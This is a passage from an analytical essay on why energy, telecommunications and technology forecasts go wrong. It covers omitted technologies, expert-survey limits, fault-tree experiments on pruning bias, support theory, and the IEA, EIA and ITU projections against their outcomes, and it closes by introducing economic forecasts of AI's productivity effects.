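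People outside government also commonly believed that the internet would arrive through household wiring. Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet* collects 244 predictions that appeared mainly in the American press between 1993 and 1995, including a group of predictions that the internet would rely on the infrastructure homes already had.

### Offshore wind in the *World Energy Outlook*

Forecasters can also leave out a technology they know about. According to the University of Technology Sydney's summary of Teske's review, the IEA did not include some energy sources, such as offshore wind, until they were contributing significantly to electricity supply. Information about offshore wind was available, because Denmark has had turbines at sea since 1991.

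Waiting to list a technology until it is large enough to matter can leave it out of long-range projections that should include it, though the rule seems sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency lists a technology once it supplies 1% of a country's electricity, and that the technology grows by 25% a year. Ten years before reaching that threshold, it would have supplied about 0.1%, so the agency would have left it out of the ten-year projection that should have included it. Under this rule, the agency adds the technology only after its fastest growth has begun, and every earlier projection assigns it nothing.

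The omission of offshore wind can explain little of the IEA's long underestimate of renewable power, which was mostly about solar, because offshore wind still supplies only a small share of the world's electricity. The omission would matter much more to someone planning the grid in Britain or Denmark. Its effect also depends on the other entries in the model. If there is a single entry for wind, users may assume it covers turbines at sea, even though its costs and shortage of good sites are those of turbines on land. In the EIA's model, including sites at sea would have relaxed one of the limits that held wind power back.

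### Expert surveys with a fixed list of topics

Some governments forecast technology by surveying large numbers of experts. Japan has done this about every five years since the early 1970s, using the Delphi method. Committees of specialists first list possible developments, such as the practical use of a certain kind of material, describing each in a sentence or so. Many more experts then estimate when each will happen and how important it is. They answer at least twice, and before the second round they see the group's first-round results so that they can reconsider.

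The method corrects some errors well. An expert with an odd view of one topic can see that nobody shares it, and averaging removes much individual error. But this happens after the committee has written the list. If the committee has left something out, the second round will make the experts more confident in their answers about everything else.

Adding more experts may not help much either. Book and Frontani mention a study in which high school students did as well as industry experts and academics at anticipating which technologies would succeed. If that result holds generally, there is little reason to expect a larger or more distinguished panel to notice what the committee missed.

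Japanese researchers have gone back to the old surveys years later and counted how many of the listed developments took place. This properly tests the experts' judgement about the listed topics, and few forecasters submit to such a test. But a technology that was not on the list can't lower the score. In the terms used for the audit of French solar panels, the count of topics that came true corresponds to precision, while recall would be the share of important new technologies that were on the list.

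Suppose a survey lists 500 topics and 350 of them come true, so its precision is 70%. Suppose historians later name the 40 new technologies that changed the country most. Recall is 75% if 30 of those were on the list and 25% if only ten were, but the survey's published score is 70% in both cases because it measures only precision.

To measure recall, somebody has to draw up the second list without looking at the first, then decide what counts as a match. Matching is hard for a technology like the internet. A survey from the 1980s could include topics on worldwide data networks or searching a database from home, but nothing resembling the web, online shopping or social networks. Readers could disagree about whether that survey included the internet, and its recall would depend on who judged the match.

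The ITU's 2005 list has the same problem. Compared with the 2011 review, it included three of the six trends, a recall of 50%. A strict marker would score it lower because the "mobile Internet" of 2005 meant much less than what people did with their phones in 2011, while a lenient one would count "multimedia phone" as a smartphone.

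## Why people overlook what is missing from a list

A forecaster who can't name every future technology can still make room for the missing ones with a catch-all category, such as "all other services". But in experiments, people assign far too little to such categories, even when they know the subject well.

### A car that won't start

The best-known experiment appeared in 1978 and was reprinted in a later collection as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, and engineers use them to estimate the risks of nuclear reactors. The three psychologists drew one for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The instructions warned that the named branches probably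 didn't cover every possibility.

College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one of two shortened trees, each missing three named branches but keeping the catch-all. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same team, reports that students with the full tree put 39% of failures under starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% under the catch-all. Cars still fail for those reasons when the tree omits them, so students who did not see those three branches should have given the catch-all the combined 46.8%, but they gave it only 14%.

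| Participants | Branches removed | Catch-all should have received | Catch-all received | Share of the missing failures that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The students in the top row answered almost as if the removed causes did not exist. If those causes are deleted from the full-tree answers and the rest are scaled up to 100%, the battery gets 43.2%, fuel 31.6%, the engine 12.4% and the catch-all 12.8%. The students' own answers were 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%.

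The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, raised the catch-all's share by 15.5 of the 38.1 percentage points needed, or 41%. Its final share was about half the correct one, which retellings often misreport as a rise half as large as it should have been. Students with the same tree moved only 16% of the missing failures into the catch-all, so Slovic and colleagues seem harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

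"Should have" here is based on the answers of other people who saw the whole tree, not on repair records. The experiment therefore measures inconsistency between people's answers, not their accuracy, and the full tree may have misled people too.

In a second study, the team got the same result. People who saw a shortened tree also judged the total chance of a starting failure to be lower. A planner who works from a short list may therefore underestimate both the total and the catch-all's share of it.

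Adding detail inside a branch made little difference, because people could judge a branch fairly well from its name alone. But people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it was split into two branches.

### How a description changes a probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained results like these with a general theory. In ordinary probability theory, an event has one probability however anyone describes it. In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions, and each description has some degree of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it as the judge perceives it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

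P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out what happens when a broad description A covers two narrower ones, A1 and A2:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Their example is a man who may fly to Miami this year. "Fly to Miami for business or for pleasure" gets at least as much support as "fly to Miami", and the two purposes judged separately get at least as much in total as the two judged together. Replacing a broad description with its parts is called unpacking. In the car experiment, listing details inside a branch had a small effect and resembles the step from the left of this formula to the middle. Splitting a branch in two had a larger effect and resembles the step from the middle to the right.

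Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner in 2005 is estimating which service will produce the most mobile traffic in 2020. Video calls have a support of 4, and browsing, music and games have 2 each. If the planner considers all four, video calls get 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%. If the list has only video calls and "anything else", and grouping the other three halves their support from 6 to 3, video calls rise to 4 / (4 + 3), or 57%, although the planner has learned nothing new. If the planner judges each service separately against "anything else", with the same halving, browsing, music and games get 33% each, and the four estimates add up to 157%.

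Brenner and Koehler describe earlier work in which people discounted the alternatives more when the named option was stronger. In one of those studies, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. Their probabilities added up to more than 100%, and the total grew when the story contained stronger evidence against every suspect. If forecasters think the same way, they will underestimate the catch-all most when they have a convincing favourite.

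Doctors make the same error in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" 69% in total. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

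The effect also appears when nobody could have forgotten the missing possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv to each estimate the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient: dying in hospital, dying later but within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. The average estimates added up to 164% instead of 100%. Forgetting can't explain the excess, because the outcomes simply divide up how long the patient might live, and the doctors knew that colleagues were judging the others. The team thinks that naming a possibility draws attention to it.

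The team tested a simpler explanation, that people overrate whatever they are asked about. Of 149 medical students, half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay and half the chance that he would die. The answers averaged 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities and neither was hidden inside a vague alternative.

Descriptions also affected what people recommended. Another 148 students read about a woman with fever and headache who had taken steroids for years. A brain scan was recommended by 20% of students when the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and by 32% when it also mentioned several conditions more dangerous than sinusitis.

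### Forgetting, refiling or trusting the list

Support theory describes the pattern but is compatible with several explanations. The simplest is that people don't think of causes that aren't listed, which psychologists call availability. The categories may also be ambiguous. Someone who sees no ignition branch may remember ignition faults but count them under "battery", since both are electrical. People might also trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, and so infer that little is left for the catch-all.

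Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, had people generate causes to measure what came to mind, and had people sort causes into categories to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad threat to such estimates. Ambiguity added to the problem when the tree's designer could not remove it from the categories. Credibility explained none of the problem, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

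The 1978 figures mostly suggest that students did not refile missing faults under related headings. If they had refiled the missing ignition faults under "battery", the battery's share should have grown much more than the engine's, but it grew by 64% and the engine's by 53%. On the other shortened tree, though, the share for ignition more than doubled while the share for mischief rose by less than half, so some students may well have put battery faults under "ignition".

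Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offer a later explanation. They suggest that people begin by giving every entry on a list an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Splitting one category into two would therefore raise its total, because it would start with two shares instead of one. In their five studies, this bias towards equal shares weakened as people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen found that the older explanations could not fully account for the bias.

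Equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment either. A shortened tree had four entries, so an equal share was 25%. A student who started there and adjusted partway towards 46.8% would have ended up above 25%, but the average answer was 14%. The students must also have considered the unlisted causes less common than people with the full tree did, and forgetting seems the best explanation.

Knowing a subject reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported in 1988 that hospitality managers showed it when judging why restaurants fail. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still gave the catch-all too little weight.

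### Remedies and how far they work

Naming more possibilities is the remedy with the best evidence. Naming three extra diagnoses raised the Stanford doctors' estimate of the probability of everything beyond the original two from 50% to 69%. The names can be fairly general, since people in the car experiment judged a named branch well without seeing its details. An agency could add an entry such as "devices that do not exist yet" without describing any of them, although these studies did not test an entry that vague.

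Asking people to think of further causes themselves is less reliable. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who generated fewer reasons for a failure gave the catch-all a larger share than people who generated more. Participants seem to have taken the difficulty of producing a long list as a sign that other causes were rare. Two further experiments suggested that this happens mainly to people who know little about the subject, while those who know more judge by the causes they recall. Asking for ten overlooked technologies might therefore improve an engineer's estimate but make a layperson's worse.

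Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge the probabilities of separate possibilities, the total exceeds 100% by less if they estimate frequencies, as in "how many cases out of 100". Asking for frequencies is worth doing because it takes no extra effort, but it can't eliminate the error, since the students in the car experiment were already estimating failures out of every 100 and still overlooked what was missing.

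General training in probability probably isn't enough to prevent this. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment on a related fault, overconfidence. People judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. They heard a 20-minute lecture that explained odds and urged them to match their confidence to their accuracy. They improved somewhat, but still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of the questions. They were right on 83% of those, whereas such odds imply at least 98%.

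Analysts can also correct the answers afterwards. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) studied experts who answer online or in a workbook without an interviewer. They modelled each answer as a weighted average of the expert's real belief, an equal share for each entry on the list, and the expert's earlier answers. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring earlier answers, that the equal share has a weight of 0.3 and the list has four entries. An expert who believes 60% will say 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 25, or 49.5%. An analyst who knows the weight can work back to 60%. Prava and colleagues found that experts still anchored on earlier answers even with a carefully designed questionnaire, which is a good argument for such corrections. But the method recovers only what the expert believes, so it cannot add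 a technology the expert has never thought of.

Any remedy that lengthens a list can push estimates too high, because unpacking raises them whether or not they were too low. Every group of Tel Aviv doctors overestimated the probability of the outcome it assessed, compared with published frequencies. Slovic and colleagues make a similar point about public debate. They describe an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste in salt by listing the unlikely ways it could escape. The audience may leave more worried because they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

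Redelmeier and colleagues therefore advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For a technology forecast, that would mean dividing the familiar technologies as finely as the new ones. An agency that lists twelve kinds of renewable power and a single entry for "fossil fuels" has probably raised its experts' estimates for renewables, and the reverse arrangement would raise their estimates for fossil fuels.

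### From a sheet of paper to an agency

The experiments differ from official forecasting in ways that could make the bias look larger or smaller than it is in an agency. Participants mostly answered alone, in one sitting, and had no reason to look anything up. An agency's staff have months, colleagues, libraries and outside reviewers, and one person may well remember what another forgot. The experiments did not test teams of that kind, so the mechanics' 41% can't be used to derive a correction factor for an official forecast.

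However, the experimenters removed causes that most drivers have heard of, and a reminder was enough to bring them to mind. The ITU's respondents in 2005 could not have recalled the smartphones of 2011, which did not exist yet. Many official forecasts also have no catch-all category, so unlisted technologies get no weight rather than too little.

The instructions in the car experiment said that the list was probably incomplete, but students still answered as if it were nearly complete. Readers may likewise treat the IEA's scenarios as forecasts, even though the IEA states that they are not.

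Pruning bias could matter even when an exclusion is deliberate. It doesn't explain why the EIA assumes current law, but it may help explain why a regulator who knows about the assumption makes so little allowance for future laws.

Slovic and colleagues also collected cases in which professional teams with plenty of time missed a way for things to go wrong. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables controlling several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Planners who built dams and levees did not expect that people would feel safe and build on the flood plain. As a result, average yearly losses grew even though floods became rarer.

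These cases show that the problem also occurs outside laboratories, but not how common it is. Slovic and colleagues picked them because something had gone wrong, and nobody has counted the assessments that left out nothing important. Some of the failures also have other explanations. The committee that reviewed the US government's large study of reactor safety was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but the committee's reasons included thin data and poor statistics, which are faults in how the study handled what it included.

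### Assumptions that outlive the evidence

Pruning bias can explain why a forecaster first overlooks something, but not why the same gap appears in the next ten editions, after the missing thing has become obvious. The political scientist William Ascher proposed an explanation in *Forecasting* (1978), a review of several decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that a forecast's core assumptions mattered more to its accuracy than the sophistication of its method, and that forecasters often kept an assumption after data had contradicted it, a habit he called assumption drag. Population forecasters, for example, kept assuming low birth rates after births had risen.

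Ascher thought specialists were partly to blame, because they take assumptions from other fields, as when an energy modeller borrows a cost curve for solar panels, and may not know when those assumptions are out of date. It is also hard to tell a new trend from a temporary blip. A single record year of solar installations could be either, so a cautious analyst will wait. But waiting becomes harder to justify with each further record year, and by the mid-2010s the IEA had seen a long run of them.

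Agencies have further reasons to keep an old scope, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Readers want to compare this year's outlook with last year's, and a change of scope spoils the comparison. Modellers inherit software that took years to build, and adding a technology to it takes more work than updating a price. An annual outlook also starts from the previous edition, which the agency has already defended in public. There is a loose parallel in the questionnaires that Prava and colleagues studied, where people's earlier answers influenced their later ones even within a single survey.

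An outsider can detect assumption drag more easily than a missing technology because data contradicting the assumption already exist, as they did for Hoekstra's solar chart.

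## How much of the forecast error scope explains

In each miss described so far, the forecaster had left something out. This is only weak evidence that the omissions caused the errors, because accurate forecasts leave things out too. The solar misses also involved outdated cost data, cautious analysts and a boom that surprised almost everyone, and some people suspect political pressure. If the IEA's and EIA's rules about which laws to count were the main cause, forecasters who never followed such rules should have done much better.

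### Forecasters with no rule about laws

Greenpeace could assume any law it liked in its scenarios, because they describe an energy system it wants governments to build. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) compared Greenpeace's and the IEA's projections with what happened. The IEA had expected solar capacity to grow by 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but the actual average was 38%. Greenpeace's scenarios from 2007 to 2010 had growth slowing to 24% to 32% a year, which also proved too low.

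Over ten years, capacity grows 25-fold at 38% a year, between 9-fold and 16-fold at Greenpeace's rates, and a little over 4-fold at the IEA's lowest rate. Greenpeace's projections were more accurate than the IEA's lower ones, but they were still too low, even though Greenpeace was free to assume any policy.

Greenpeace may still have shared another exclusion with the IEA. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, by Creutzig and colleagues, gives most weight to learning and to policies aimed at solar power. Learning, the leading explanation, cut panel costs by about 23% with each doubling of capacity, and many models represented this poorly. Many also reduced all climate policy to a single carbon price, which misses programmes such as Germany's guaranteed payments for solar electricity. And because the models assume that people always choose the cheapest option,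 they left out homeowners who paid extra for rooftop panels. Those are all exclusions, but Creutzig also blames wrong values, since modellers expected nuclear power and other alternatives to be cheaper than they turned out to be.

They also tested part of this explanation by putting the actual growth and costs of solar power, with a revised learning rate, into REMIND, a global model of energy, the economy and the climate. Without subsidies, solar supplied 30% of the world's electricity in 2050 under pessimistic assumptions about how far costs could fall, and up to 50% under optimistic ones. An earlier comparison of scenarios that kept warming below 2°C had put the share between 5% and 17%. Some of the difference must come from REMIND itself, because the earlier figures came from several models. But the way a model treats cost seems able to double its solar projection without any new law.

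Firms that sell forecasts have no rule against guessing what governments will do, but their solar forecasts were also too low. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* collected their figures in 2019. Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW until 2024. BloombergNEF's low case stayed at or below 124 GW a year to 2021, and its high case averaged about 151 GW. The IEA's renewables forecast was higher than Wood Mackenzie's, at about 140 GW a year to 2024. The world added about 540 GW in 2024, more than four times what Wood Mackenzie had expected.

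PV Tech set out to criticise the IEA but conceded that most respected research firms had been conservative too. Caution makes commercial sense because a client who builds a panel factory on an inflated forecast may lose the factory, while one who builds too small loses only some sales. Caution also looked reasonable in 2019, when Chinese demand was weak and PV Tech thought even that year's high forecast was out of reach.

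Caution in commercial forecasts can spread to other forecasts. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, a body of climate scenario modellers, now flags scenarios whose solar growth to 2030 doesn't fit a BloombergNEF market outlook, according to its *Solar PV Capacity*. The modellers acknowledge the limits of such outlooks and use them only to set broad ranges. But if the outlooks are still too cautious, the check will flag some of the most accurate scenarios.

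The evidence for political pressure is weaker. The well-documented American campaign against the IEA dates from 2025, but the agency's solar projections had been too low since 2002. Governments may have pressured the IEA privately before 2025, but pressure on one agency can't explain why independent forecasters made the same error. Greenpeace, which wanted more solar power, also projected too little.

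Ericsson reviewed ten years of its own forecasts and found that the early ones had been too low on smartphones, fourth-generation (4G) subscriptions and traffic, even though the company sells telecommunications network equipment and so had a commercial interest in high forecasts. The early forecasts had been too high on laptops and tablets with their own 4G connections, because people connected those devices through their phones instead.

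Ericsson's 2015 forecast got the number of smartphones right but underestimated traffic. A faster 4G rollout was part of the reason, but the company also describes three shocks. An American operator stopped counting popular video services against customers' data limits in 2015, a new operator in India offered very cheap 4G in 2017, and price competition in China helped push world traffic growth to around 90% in 2018. A forecaster could have listed "prices" as a factor in 2015 but could not have known that an Indian company would start a price war two years later. If this counted as a scope exclusion, the term would cover every surprise.

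### The same model under a wider policy rule

Comparing different forecasters leaves many things uncontrolled. An agency's own alternative cases are cleaner, because the model stays the same and only the rule about laws changes. If R is the reference case, W the case with the wider rule and A the actual outcome, then

share of the miss due to the rule = (W − R) / (A − R)

For American wind power, the EIA's two projections for 2014 give (66 − 44) / (66 − 44), or 100%.

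The EIA's 2016 outlook also included two cases with different policy assumptions. In the reference case, wind and solar output rose from 227 billion kilowatt-hours to 950 billion in 2040, according to Daily Energy Insider's *EIA projections show substantial increases in efficiency, renewable energy generation*. In the "extended policies" case, which assumed that laws due to expire would continue, output reached 1,236 billion. That is 30% more output in 2040 but about 40% more growth, since both cases start from the same level.

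Nobody can calculate the rule's share of the forecast error yet, because 2040 is 14 years away. If output in 2040 is 1,236 billion kilowatt-hours, the rule will account for the whole error. At 1,522 billion it will account for half, and at 2,000 billion about a quarter.

In the earlier illustration for world solar power, holding additions flat from 2015 gave 490 GW over nine years, about 1,660 GW too little. Counting governments' plans as well as their laws raised solar additions by 20% in the IEA's 2025 outlook, and almost doubled them by 2040 in its 2017 outlook. A 20% increase would have closed about 6% of the gap, and a doubling about 30%. The ratios come from other editions of the outlook, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They suggest that the policy rule explains much less of the forecast error for solar power than for American wind.

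Both percentages are probably too low, because even the wider cases leave out laws that governments will pass later. Those cases also come from models that may respond too weakly to policy, as the Berkeley tests of the EIA's limits on wind suggest.

Comparing successive editions of a forecast doesn't isolate the effect of scope, because several inputs usually change together. The EIA's projections for renewable power rose sharply between its 2015 and 2016 outlooks. EIA's *Higher renewable capacity additions in AEO2016 reflect policy changes and cost reductions* (2016) attributes the rise to a five-year extension of the tax credits, the Clean Power Plan (a federal limit on power plant emissions), lower technology costs and some changes in state law. It does not give each factor's share of the increase.

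In the article's reference case, wind construction slows once its credit expires, but the number of large solar plants keeps growing after their credit falls from 30% to 10%, because their costs continue to fall. A forecast based on current law can also include too much. The reference case included the Clean Power Plan, which the Supreme Court suspended in February 2016 and which never took effect.

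### A wider scope that overshot

If omissions were the main cause of error, forecasters who added what they had missed should have become more accurate. The ITU tried this after its 2011 review found the old traffic estimates too low. Its *IMT traffic estimates for the years 2020 to 2030* (2015) discusses more than a dozen drivers of growth, including video, app downloads, sharper screens, cloud computing, connected machines, and homes that use mobile networks in place of a fixed line.

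China, Ericsson and Nokia each supplied one of the report's three estimates. China's is the most detailed and most often quoted. China estimated traffic at 62 exabytes a month in 2020, 607 in 2025 and 5,016 in 2030 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Ericsson's *More than half a billion 5G subscriptions by the end of 2021* (2021) gives the outcome for the end of 2020, and Ericsson (2026) gives the outcomes for the end of 2025.

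| | China's estimate | Outcome | Estimate ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in 2020 (exabytes a month) | 62 | 49 | 1.3 |
| Traffic in 2025 (exabytes a month) | 607 | 203 | 3.0 |
| Subscriptions in 2025, without machines (billions) | 13.8 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Monthly use per subscription in 2025, without machines (gigabytes) | 39.4 | about 17 | 2.4 |
| Connected machines in 2025 (billions) | 34 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
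| Video's share of traffic in 2025 | 81% | 75% | 1.1 |

The 203 exabytes include home broadband delivered over mobile networks, which belongs in the comparison because the ITU listed it as a driver of traffic. Without it, the outcome is 146 exabytes, and the estimate was more than four times too high. Actual use per subscription is calculated by dividing 146 exabytes by 8.8 billion subscriptions. The video share in the estimate excludes machine traffic.

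Including connected machines added some error. The forecast overestimated their number nearly eightfold, but they account for only 64 of the 404 excess exabytes, or 16%. The forecast had video's share of traffic nearly right. Most of the error came from overestimating the number of subscriptions and how much each would be used, both of which were well within the forecast's scope.

The long list of drivers had little effect on the forecast. China's analysts extended a curve fitted to total traffic from 2005 to 2012, when it grew from under one petabyte a month to 885 (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte). The curve implied growth of about 55% a year throughout the 2020s, but actual growth averaged about 24% between 2020 and 2025. The ITU mentioned better video compression, which cuts traffic, but only as a way of coping with growth. A reader who checked the report's text against a list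 of possible omissions would have been wrongly reassured.

Ericsson's estimate in the same report erred in the opposite direction on at least one input, monthly traffic per smartphone. It assumed this traffic, 600 megabytes in 2013, would grow by 30% a year at first and by 15% in 2030. If the rate fell steadily, a phone would have used about 9 gigabytes a month in 2025, but the actual average was 22. Both teams used the same list of drivers, yet one expected far too much traffic and the other too little per phone, so the list can't have caused both errors.

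The overshoot took time to appear. *The Road Towards 6G* (2021), a survey of wireless research, judged the ITU's estimate correct because traffic had reached 33 exabytes a month by the end of 2019. But annual growth fell from nearly 100% in 2018 to between 20% and 25% in 2024, according to *Mobile data traffic* (2025) by ComCom, the Swiss communications regulator. In a test that stopped in 2020, the wider scope would have looked like a success.

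The outcomes in the table are themselves estimates. Ericsson measures traffic in about 100 networks and scales the results up to the world. According to Light Reading's *Ericsson lops exabytes off stats and shows why telcos don't spend*, it revised its total for the third quarter of 2023 down from more than 140 exabytes a month to about 130. An error of that size could affect the comparison for 2020 but could not explain a threefold gap in 2025.

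Commercial interest may have contributed to the error this time. Watson writes in *Spectrum policymakers need to keep a close eye on mobile data growth* that the mobile industry has often cited "exponential" traffic growth at the ITU when asking for more radio frequencies. Nokia's estimate that traffic would grow 26-fold to 70-fold over the 2020s fits that account. But Ericsson had the same interest as Nokia and underestimated phone use, so commercial interest doesn't reliably predict the direction of the error.

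A forecast's scope can also be too wide. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet was using about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy could take half of the grid's output within a decade. They included office computers and telephone exchanges, which people used mostly for other things. They also assumed that a computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times too much. Koomey and colleagues at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory went through the components and cut the 8% figure to roughly 1%. An audit that looked only for omissions would have missed both errors.

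### Why solar scenarios differ

Statistical studies of many scenarios are a less anecdotal way to compare causes. Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021), in *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*, collected 1,550 scenarios, 1,360 of them from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. They labelled each scenario by its policy assumptions, the type of model, what the model covered and the kind of organisation behind it, and used machine learning to find which labels best predicted the amount of solar power in a scenario.

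In the full set, policy assumptions mattered most. In the 190 scenarios from outside the IPCC, which cover a wider range of outcomes, the model's boundaries and the type of organisation mattered most. This second result is the best statistical evidence that scope affects solar projections. The IPCC scenarios also had consistently less solar power and higher capital costs than the others.

Policy is prominent in the full set partly because of how modellers built the scenarios. Jaxa-Rozen told pv magazine that IPCC scenarios are designed mainly around the type and ambition of climate policy, with somewhat less attention to technology. If modellers vary their policy assumptions widely but barely change their cost assumptions, policy will predict most of the differences between their results, regardless of how much costs matter in the real world.

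The main analysis leaves out cost assumptions because only 116 of the 1,550 scenarios published explicit cost data. In *Drivers of photovoltaic uncertainty*, a commentary on the study, Eker points this out but still concludes that who made a scenario, when and how, matters more than technical and economic assumptions. The data don't support that ranking. An organisation's type may predict its solar figures because renewable energy companies assume cheaper panels than climate modellers do.

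The study also explains differences between scenarios for 2050, not forecast errors. An omission shared by every model would not show up as a difference between scenarios. Learning is the obvious candidate for such an omission, since many models restrict it.

Hindcasting avoids this difficulty by running a model over past years and comparing its output with what happened. Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte did this for 31 European countries in *Using retrospective modeling to inform choices in developing bottom-up electricity system models*. They tested several versions of one electricity model, adding features such as technology learning, and found that the additions that improved accuracy most differed by country. This makes it hard to give a single figure for the error an omission causes, but some variation is to be expected, since a small country's purchases barely affect the world price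 of solar panels.

### The misses people remember

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from forecasts that somebody had a reason to check. Hoekstra's chart is famous because the IEA was wrong about solar power. The same outlooks, made under the same rules, got total energy demand about right, but that result is rarely shared.

This kind of selection can make a harmless practice look dangerous. Suppose an archive contains 200 forecasts, 180 of which hold policy fixed, and that one in ten of each kind goes badly wrong. There will be 18 bad misses with fixed policy and two without. A historian who collects only these 20 misses will find that 90% of them held policy fixed, although the practice makes no difference. To see that, the historian would also have to read the 180 forecasts that did not go badly wrong.

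Harmless exclusions are easy to find. The EIA leaves out off-grid electricity, which hardly affects its national totals. The ITU tied its 1997 internet forecast to telephone lines, which caused little error over four years. An early Ericsson forecast would have been more accurate if it had left out 4G laptops. Forecasters also get no credit for leaving out the many products that failed.

Most of the well-known forecast errors also involve technologies that grew quickly. A list drawn from solar panels and mobile phones gives the impression that forecasters habitually underestimate growth. The IEA's nuclear projections and the ITU's 2015 estimates were too high, but they have received far less attention.

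Hindsight adds a further bias, because usually nobody knows which factors matter to a forecast until afterwards. A critic can always name something that a failed forecast left out. Scope can then be blamed for every miss, so blaming it doesn't explain why a particular forecast failed.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would begin with a complete series, such as every edition of an outlook, and include every quantity in it. The data that Lopez, Pourjamal and Breyer released on three decades of IEA outlooks come close to this. Researchers would then record each edition's exclusions from its text before looking at the outcomes, ideally with two people working separately, since they will disagree about borderline cases such as shale gas. They would also need forecasts of the same quantity by forecasters who chose different scopes. Finally, they would have to treat successive editions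 as related, because twenty outlooks from one model that leaves out the same feedback are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

This comparison would show whether forecasts with a given exclusion tend to be less accurate. To find out how much of a particular error the exclusion caused, the agency would have to rerun its old model with later information. Here is an invented example for a country that ended up with 500 GW of solar power.

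| Run of the old model | Projected capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Old laws, old costs | 100 |
| Later laws, old costs | 130 |
| Old laws, later costs | 200 |
| Later laws, later costs | 400 |

Changing the laws first raises the projection by a factor of 1.3. Changing them once the costs have changed raises it by a factor of 2, because a subsidy does more when panels are cheap. Neither order is the right one, so a reasonable compromise is to average the two effects on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling alike. The laws then explain 30% of the fivefold miss and the costs 56%. The remaining 14% comes from factors that neither correction covers. An agency that ran only the first two cases would conclude that the laws explained 16%.

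Researchers outside the agencies mostly can't rerun old forecasts, because they would need the old software and its inputs. Most of the solar scenarios that Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte collected did not even include published costs. The EIA could rerun a few old editions of its own forecast in full. This would take some staff time, and would show more about the current-law rule than further argument over charts.

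## Economic forecasts of AI and the effects they leave out

Most official forecasts of AI's effect on the economy are less than two years old, so there are few outcomes to test them against. But they are easier to inspect than an energy model, because many economists start from a short multiplication that readers can redo on paper.

Economic forecasts of AI usually estimate its effect on productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour or per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for equipment as well as labour, so it rises only when people get more out of the same hours and machines. Budget offices watch both because tax revenue grows with output.

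### A multiplication with four inputs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that certain tasks account for $10 of every $100 an economy spends on production, and that AI makes them 20% cheaper. The economy saves $2 in every $100, so its productivity rises by about 2%. This follows a general rule called Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain to the whole economy from a small improvement is roughly the share of the economy it affects times the saving there.

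The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this theorem to estimate how much AI would raise productivity in the United States over ten years. His calculation has four inputs:

gain in TFP = exposed share of tasks × part of that share worth automating × saving in labour × labour's share of costs

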